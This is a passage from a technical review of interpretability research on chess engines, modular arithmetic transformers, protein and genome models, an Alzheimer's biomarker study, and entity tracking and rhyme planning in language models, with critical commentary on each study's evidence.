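$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^- \quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T.$$

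Here $T$ is the length of the best line, and $\tilde T$ is usually $T-5$, so that even the last worse line runs for several moves. The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the best line as in every worse one. The minimised term keeps the vector sparse. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also skip pairs of lines that the search scored about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

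Suppose a layer has two activations. After one move, the better line exceeds the worse one by 1 in the first activation and by 3 in the second. After two moves, it is still ahead by 1 in the first but behind by 2 in the second. If the constraints demand a margin of 1 at both depths, the smallest vector that satisfies them is $\mathbf{v}=(1,0)$. It gives no weight to the second activation, because the difference there is larger but inconsistent. The margin is necessary because without it, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities above and be the smallest solution.

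A real layer has far more activations than there are constraints, often thousands, so many vectors can satisfy the constraints, and some will describe only the position they came from. The method therefore depends heavily on how the researchers handle the candidates afterwards.

To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spans. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from human games 7,857. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy head, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs hardly differed (728 and 730), so the gap arises inside the network. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, but we can't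 tell from the count whether the extra directions matter for choosing moves.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

A useful concept should help with positions other than the one it came from. The researchers looked for other positions whose better and worse lines satisfy the same inequalities, and called these prototypes. They then tried to teach each concept to a student network, an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose the latest copy whose top move matched the teacher's on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes.

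Training brought the student's move probabilities $\pi_s$ closer to the teacher's, $\pi_t$, by reducing

$$\sum_{x\in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\,\pi_s(x)\big),$$

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The test was how often the student then chose the teacher's top move on prototypes it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

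The remaining concepts were efficient to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched the teacher as often as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less.

In the same comparison, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random test positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, perhaps because they are positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero makes mistakes. The filter shows that a set of positions is instructive, but it is weaker evidence that the positions share one specific idea.

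The novelty filter checks whether AlphaZero's games describe a concept vector better than human games do. For each set of games, the researchers computed basis vectors, $\mathbf{u}_i^a$ for AlphaZero and $\mathbf{u}_i^h$ for humans, and reconstructed $\mathbf{v}$ from the first $k$ of them. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

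They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

The score favours the candidates somewhat because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also measures what grandmasters have played, which can differ from what they know. A player may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

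### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants have all held world championship titles. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines. In the third, they worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats. The researchers never labelled the concepts or explained them in words.

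The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and in every phase they summarised their thinking in their own words. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

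The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16, but with 7 of 15 the improvement is 9 points.

One puzzle shows what the players had to find. At move 9, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, which is a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away with a pawn, and only then retreats it to e3. This seems to waste time, but the point appears several moves later:

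| Moves | What happens on the board |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | The bishop provokes Black's pawn into moving from h7 to h6 |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to e3 and Black castles |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 | The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen then takes a pawn there |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's knight moves out of the way of the bishop on g7, which now attacks the queen |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets the queen go, and then takes the bishop |

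White has given up the queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, together worth about six. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to develop pieces, while Black's king is vulnerable because Black's h-pawn has moved to h6. According to the paper, White is better here but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one line, this prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, even though White's king is nearby on b1. The grandmaster missed both ideas. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

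### Did the players learn the concepts?

All four players improved, and the share of puzzles they solved together rose from 25 to 47 percent. But one player, who had solved none at first, accounted for five of the 11 additional puzzles. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time.

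The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers, with eight rises, three zeros and two falls, so an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain might still be significant with the larger figure, but this calculation treats the 13 changes as independent, and they came from only four people.

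The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The paper doesn't describe any players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who studied its lines for unrelated positions. The improvement could therefore come partly from practice. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so neither phase should be easier on average. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other, and the researchers list varying difficulty among the factors that may have affected the scores.

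The players may also have learned what kind of answer to expect. Every puzzle came from a position where AlphaZero's move was hard to find, even for a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero. After a dozen solutions like 9.Bg5, a grandmaster might start to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that grandmasters should be harder to influence because they always look for ideas that aren't obvious, but they acknowledge that the size of the effect is unclear.

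A different design could show whether players learned the concepts or the style of puzzle. Researchers could show a player AlphaZero's lines for two concepts and then test the player on four. Scores should rise mainly for those two if the player learned the concepts, and for all four if the player learned the style of puzzle. In the actual study, players saw solutions for every concept they were tested on. Each player also had a different set of concepts, so no concept has results from more than one player.

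*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, questions whether the players lacked the concepts. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness, but to choose 9.Bg5 for AlphaZero's reason, they have to see the queen sacrifice five moves ahead and judge the resulting position. The post suggests that the grandmasters may have missed the moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the researchers derived each concept from lines that the tree search had already calculated. But the objection doesn't explain why the players then improved on new puzzles, unless they had learned which lines were worth calculating, which might be a large part of what a chess concept is.

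According to the Lichess post, one of the participants was Vladimir Kramnik, who had already analysed AlphaZero's games for the study by McGrath and colleagues. The published table doesn't identify the players, so readers can't tell whether this experience helped him.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. They note that their method finds only concepts that the network represents linearly and with few activations, and that it looks for one concept per plan, though a plan may combine several. The study shows that a direction in a network's activations can be used to find positions from which top players may learn something, but it doesn't establish what they learned.

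### Contrastive features in Leela

The convex method solves a separate problem for each candidate. A sparse autoencoder could instead learn many features at once. Poupart (2024) tried this on Leela networks in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. Each input joins the activations for a starting position with those for a later position from either a better or a worse line. Poupart sampled the lines from the network's own outputs, without a full tree search.

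The autoencoder divides its features into two groups. The features $c$ should represent what the two lines have in common, and the features $d$ what distinguishes them. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1\big],$$

where + marks the better line and − the worse one. The first term penalises common features that differ between the lines. The second penalises any distinguishing feature that is active in both.

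The checks on the result were not encouraging. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a better or a worse line. According to the paper's table, the probe reached an $F_1$ of 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the common ones, although in the text the common features are said to do better. Guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds of line are equally frequent. Either way, the two groups of features differ very little in how well they separate better lines from worse ones, which is where training should have made them differ.

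Poupart also picked some features by hand and named them based on the positions that activate them most. One seemed to be about protecting pieces and another about the threat of a rook move. Other features responded mainly to the corner square a1 or to a single line of play, so they reflected memorised details of the data. Poupart presents the work as preliminary. It doesn't use interventions to test whether the features affect Leela's moves, or test whether a person or another network could learn from them. With the convex method, by contrast, candidates had to improve a student network before anyone tried to interpret them.

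### Concepts written as programs

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) starts from explanations that people can read. A language model proposes a motif, which is a short program that takes a position and returns true or false. Press and Golubev run the program on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the good positions and 5.5 percent of the bad ones. The researchers keep a motif if its rate is more than one percentage point higher in the good positions and it doesn't largely duplicate a motif already in the collection. After 100 rounds of proposals and feedback, the collection can help explain why an engine prefers one move to another.

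A motif can fit a few examples without explaining why the best move is good. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true after the best move and false after the alternative. To detect this, Press and Golubev had Stockfish 18 generate continuations after both moves. They added a third group of positions from continuations that begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. These positions look similar to the good ones, so a superficial motif will usually be true of them too. They tested each motif on eight unseen positions from each group and scored it by the lowest of its three accuracies.

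On 100 test positions, eight language models scored between 0.03 and 0.17 when they simply proposed motifs for the given move, and between 0.17 and 0.30 when they used motifs from their own collections. The improvement is large, but a program that tossed a coin for every position would still do better, averaging about 0.35. Real motifs can score worse than a coin because they give the same answer for similar boards, so an irrelevant motif is often wrong about a whole group and scores zero.

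Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The players preferred the explanation from the collection in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the preference could be due to chance. The preference was stronger on questions where the players agreed with each other. The study did not test whether the players played better afterwards.

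The method never examines a network's activations, and Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs match the engine's reasoning. Most of the motifs are familiar, such as an advantage in material or having both bishops. A few are stranger, such as one that requires a two-point lead counting only the pieces inside a central block of squares. A language model proposed all the motifs, so the search covers only those that such a model can produce as short programs.

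### Directions without names

A vector from AlphaZero's network may help a student network play better even if people can't tell what the vector represents. Someone has to explain it in words that already refer to other concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind 9.Bg5 roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals. Many strong moves fit that description, so a player who had read only that would be unlikely to find the bishop move. The researchers concede that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles for this concept have in common.

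The researchers tried to clarify the new concepts by drawing a graph of how they relate to known ones. The concept behind 9.Bg5, for example, is linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links help to place the concept, but many ordinary plans also gain space or recapture pieces. Naming a new concept in terms of known ones tends to leave out what is new about it.

A concept may also be hard to describe because it isn't a single concept. The vector might combine several familiar ideas that happened to occur in the same lines, and its prototypes would then be good puzzles with little in common. The student network's improvement doesn't rule this out, because a mixed set of good puzzles would also improve it.

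Motifs written as programs avoid vagueness, since anyone can run them on a new position, but a single motif can still combine several ideas. In the collection from one language model, 37 of 44 motifs did, so a motif could be true for different reasons in different positions. Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that uses probes to read 21 named concepts from Leela and has a language model write a commentary based on the five most relevant. When they converted the commentary into programs, it scored 0.05, hardly better than the 0.03 the same language model scored without the probes. The commentary on one knight move correctly mentioned that the knight stood in the centre, but this did little to separate the positions where the move had worked from those where it hadn't.

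Schut and colleagues taught concepts through examples rather than words, and suggest that players could learn more by trying their own moves and seeing AlphaZero's replies. Researchers could also test a proposed description of a concept by having one group of players study the prototypes, a second read only the description, and a third get both. If the description left out something important, the second group would do worse than the first on new puzzles.

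## The same methods on arithmetic, proteins and genomes

Outside board games, researchers can check much less of what an interpretability method finds. Modular addition is an exception, because they know every correct answer and can test a proposed algorithm against all of them. For proteins, databases list only some of the properties a network might represent. For a disease, researchers may have only each patient's diagnosis to check against.

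### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, much like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

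The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which give a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values to add the two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

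The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock with $w = 30°$, 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores $\cos 0° = 1$, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

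A single frequency leaves some wrong answers with scores very close to 1, so the network adds up the scores from five, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The following table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally:

| $k$ | Answer 37 (correct) | Answer 38 | Answer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
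| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With $k = 14$ alone, the network could hardly tell 45 from 37, but the other frequencies separate them clearly.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions clearly worse. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the simplified network predicted better than the original. The local rules in Othello-GPT are a much less complete explanation, since they account for only part of that network's predictions.

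The explanation also clarified why the network generalised so late in training. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from saved copies of the network and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. The damage grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The network was already building the general algorithm during this period, and the sharp rise came when it discarded its memorised answers. But this measurement requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so it couldn't have predicted the rise.

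### A different algorithm for the same sums

The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them, so that attention could no longer do the multiplying. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but they used a different algorithm, which the researchers named Pizza.

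It uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1. They are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the edge. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, much closer to the edge. Since 15° and 195° are opposite directions, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 is also on this line, so the line identifies the answer.

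To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, since twice 15° and twice 195° both give 30°. It can do this without multiplying, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The resulting score for an answer is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces the problem. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 percent of pairs, and three circles for 91.4 percent.

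When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the output scores, and the clock formula about 75 percent. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted 75 percent as a reasonable fit. The researchers could tell the two algorithms apart because they had the network's score for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an exact formula for the scores each algorithm would produce.

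Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the networks could use attention. Networks with more attention tended to use Clock, and those with less tended to use Pizza. But only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6 to 12 percent for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add. Perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned, even on a task this simple.

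Researchers have since looked for a common principle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that training produces these frequencies through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an early advantage.

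*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no known formula-based algorithm. Researchers can still check every output of a network that performs them, but they have no candidate algorithm to compare with its internal computation.

### Proteins and a partial answer key

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models learn from millions of these chains, typically by predicting hidden amino acids. Although a chess program can find every pin in a position, no program can compute everything each part of a protein does. Researchers therefore rely on databases such as Swiss-Prot, whose curators record known binding sites, structural regions and other properties.

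In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on each of the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot and scored the matches by $F_1$, as Karvonen and colleagues had done for chess. But the database's labels are often much coarser than the features. One feature responds to only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain (a region found in certain enzymes), while Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature was active only inside these domains, yet its recall was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1.

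They counted a feature as matching a concept if its $F_1$ was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins:

| | Single neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matching a concept, in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share matching a concept | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The number of different concepts matched is more informative than the increase from 46 to 2,548, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. A larger dictionary also has more chances to match a concept by accident, but SAEs of the same size on a network with shuffled weights matched none of the more complex biological concepts. Those SAEs did have hundreds of features for individual amino acid types, which are easy to read from the input.

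Even so, 143 is only a third of the 433 concepts. When a concept has no matching feature, the SAE may have missed it or the network may not represent it, as with forks in chess. The threshold is also lenient, since a feature can pass with a precision of 0.34 if it responds somewhere in every labelled domain.

Simon and Zou tested whether features affect predictions by using an easily measured pattern, the amino acid glycine at every third position in collagen-like proteins. They strengthened three features for this pattern at one glycine, and the network gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features for glycine in general affected only the edited position. This is good causal evidence for a simple pattern, but testing a feature for a binding site this way is harder because there is no equally clear sign of success.

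A protein's shape is easier to check than its function, because laboratories have measured many structures. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a much larger version of ESM-2 together with ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from ESM-2's activations. ESMFold's predictions differed from the measured structures by 3.1 ångströms on average (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The difference rose to 3.2 ångströms when the researchers replaced the activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and to 15.1 when they removed the activations altogether.

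The SAE therefore preserves most of the information that matters for the shape. But the structures predicted with and without it differed from each other by an average of 3.1 ångströms, about as much as either differed from the measurements. So the SAE can substantially change the predicted structures of individual proteins even when the average accuracy stays the same.

Onkar Gujral and colleagues at MIT published a related study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* explains that an SAE expands a protein's representation from, for example, 480 neurons to 20,000 features. Many of the features matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. The MIT article calls the study the first to use SAEs on protein language models, but Simon and Zou's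 preprint appeared in 2024. An outside researcher quoted in The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* described the MIT study as one of the first of several similar papers.

### Features that match nothing in the database

Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20 percent of Simon and Zou's features across the layers, while computed descriptions of the game accounted for at least 80 percent in Zhang's Othello network. A protein feature without a match may respond to a property that biologists haven't discovered, or to a known one that curators haven't recorded for the relevant proteins. It may also be an artefact of the SAE's training.

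Simon and Zou found examples of missing database labels. One feature responds to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in some enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the corresponding label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for the remaining protein, so the comparison with Swiss-Prot had wrongly counted the feature's response to it as an error.

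Such gaps distort the scores. Suppose a feature is active at 100 sites, and the database labels 80 of them as having the property. If 15 of the other 20 also have it but are unlabeled, the measured precision is 0.80 and the true precision is 0.95. A researcher who discards features with a precision below 0.9 would lose this one. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a false positive for a knight on f3 is always a real error.

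Simon and Zou used another feature to suggest where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. One of the enzymes had labelled binding sites next to the amino acids that activate the feature, so they proposed the corresponding sites in enzymes without labels. No database confirmed these sites, so they remain untested predictions.

For features without database matches, Simon and Zou also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to write descriptions. Claude received information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and used its description to predict the feature's strongest activation in other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72. Many descriptions therefore help identify the right proteins, but they may not name the property that activates the feature, because related proteins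 share many properties. Claude also received the proteins' database records, so the test was not independent of existing annotations.

Later studies deal with the missing labels in different ways. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats features that help predict a property but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *PLM-eXplain* separates the part of a protein's representation that known properties describe from the rest, so the unexplained information stays visible.

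Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, found that ordinary SAE features often mix several concepts, and used biological annotations during training to separate them. This should make the features easier to name, but a match with an annotation is then weaker evidence that the network had a separate feature for it. The method also gives no direct help with properties that nobody has annotated, and there can be many of these. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had recorded only about 350 motifs (short functional patterns) in the main database for animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

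A feature found in a protein model can lead to a testable prediction. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model trained to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments used in research and medicine, lose their shape. It reports that features associated with high temperatures responded to known stabilising factors, such as the chemical bonds that hold parts of the chain together, and to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory could test whether one of these amino acids matters by replacing it and measuring whether the nanobody becomes less stable. If it doesn't, the feature may simply reflect which amino acids tend to occur together in stable nanobodies.

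### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Its developers used an SAE to look for biological features and found one, number 19,746, associated with prophages. Prophages are stretches of viral DNA inserted into the genomes of bacteria and other single-celled organisms. The training data had no prophage labels, so the feature suggests that the model learned to recognize prophages on its own.

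*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, it was clearly active in prophage regions and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy or responded to regions that were not prophages. With nearby activations grouped into regions, the feature reached an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636 (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing). A classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task reached 0.680.

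That is a good result for a single feature found without labels, but examples only from genomes where it works well would have made it look more reliable than it is. The uneven results also leave it unclear what the feature represents. It may respond to only some families of viruses, or to a property that many prophages share with other DNA. The benchmark can show where the feature and the labels disagree but not why, and some of the disagreements may be errors in the labels.

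### A possible marker of Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim in this area came in 2026 from Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and tools. It concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the biotechnology company Prima Mente. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes the model's training on proprietary human DNA sequences that included methylation, a chemical modification that helps regulate genes. Prima Mente used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

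Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what the detector relies on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. The researchers trained an SAE and estimated each feature's influence on the diagnosis from how sensitive the output was to it. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected, because earlier work had linked the disease to changes in methylation but not to fragment length.

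The researchers next tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible inputs, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. These data came from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. A simple logistic regression on the 11 inputs then made predictions for 25 people from another cohort, and the researchers built comparison models with other kinds of input. The score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5:

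| Input to the simple model | Score on the other cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Testing on another cohort is a strength because the two groups differed in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories had handled the samples. A pattern specific to the first group could easily have failed on the second. The result suggests that fragment length carries some information about the disease. But with only 25 people, the score could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so it is also uncertain whether length generalises better than methylation.

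The combined model scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which is about the same as guessing. Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. The result fits that explanation, but a model that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples, rather than a feature of the disease, would also fail on the Parkinson's data.

In its post, Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected. Its promotional page, *Life Sciences*, is far less cautious and describes the result as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The trade publication GEN repeats the claim about fragment patterns without reporting any new test. It also reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 percent success, and that a clinical study is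 using the model at 15 sites in the UK. Both reports concern the full model and are not evidence for the simpler marker.

The claim about the model and the claim about the disease need separate evidence. Pleiades could rely on fragment length because of a flaw in its training data, which would make the interpretation correct but the marker useless. Fragment length could also be a good marker even if Goodfire had misread the model. The 25 people in the other cohort provide evidence only about the marker. To test the interpretation, researchers could change the fragment-length features inside Pleiades and measure how its diagnoses change.

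The same distinction limits what a larger study could show. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way. If laboratories collect and process all the blood samples in the same way, and the researchers fix the 11 inputs in advance, such a study could show whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's. Explaining why it does would still require experiments on how the disease changes the way DNA breaks apart and enters the blood.

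## Which findings hold in language and image models

Game-playing networks can represent the board and represent moves before making them, and one Leela network ranked a mate in one below a pawn capture. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover much of the board from the networks' activations. Researchers have looked for counterparts to all four results in language models and usually found them in a weaker or different form.

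### Tracking a described situation

Language models can answer questions about who has what in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that this ability appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and exceeds human performance on naturalistic narratives. But correct answers don't show whether a model keeps a running record of the situation, as Othello-GPT does of the board.

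*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes changes ("Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2.") and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A program can compute the contents after every sentence, so the labels are as exact as in Othello.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the last word before the answer. One set of probes had to identify which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Another set only had to determine whether an object was in the box the question was about, and was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At this point the model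 seems to have gathered the contents of only one of the seven boxes.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the earlier contents of that box. If the model applied the changes one by one through its layers, probes should find older contents in earlier layers and newer contents in later ones. They found no such order. The model seems to combine the relevant sentences in parallel once it reaches the question. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a similar result for swaps, where models change only the link that the question requires and leave the rest unchanged.

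In a patching experiment, Tang and colleagues copied activations into the model's run on the original text from its run on another text, which had different objects and a different sentence order. The model then named objects from the original text, but chose them by the answer's position in the other text. Its middle-layer activations therefore contain something like a pointer to a place in the text, which later layers use to look up the object.

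This method can cause errors because, when the text removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that lowers the probability of naming that object anywhere. If the text removes an apple from one box while another box also holds an apple, the tag would suppress both. The researchers predicted several kinds of error from this mechanism, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

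The difference from Othello-GPT makes sense because Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move at every turn, and whether a move is legal can depend on discs anywhere on the board. A language model can work out what it needs when a question comes, because attention still gives it access to the earlier text. The low scores also don't rule out a complete record, which could be spread over many tokens or stored in a form that these probes can't read, as happened when researchers probed Othello-GPT for disc colour rather than ownership.

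### Rhymes chosen before the line

A model that writes one word at a time could rhyme by improvising, choosing a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word early and this representation influences the words leading up to that word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in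 "habit".

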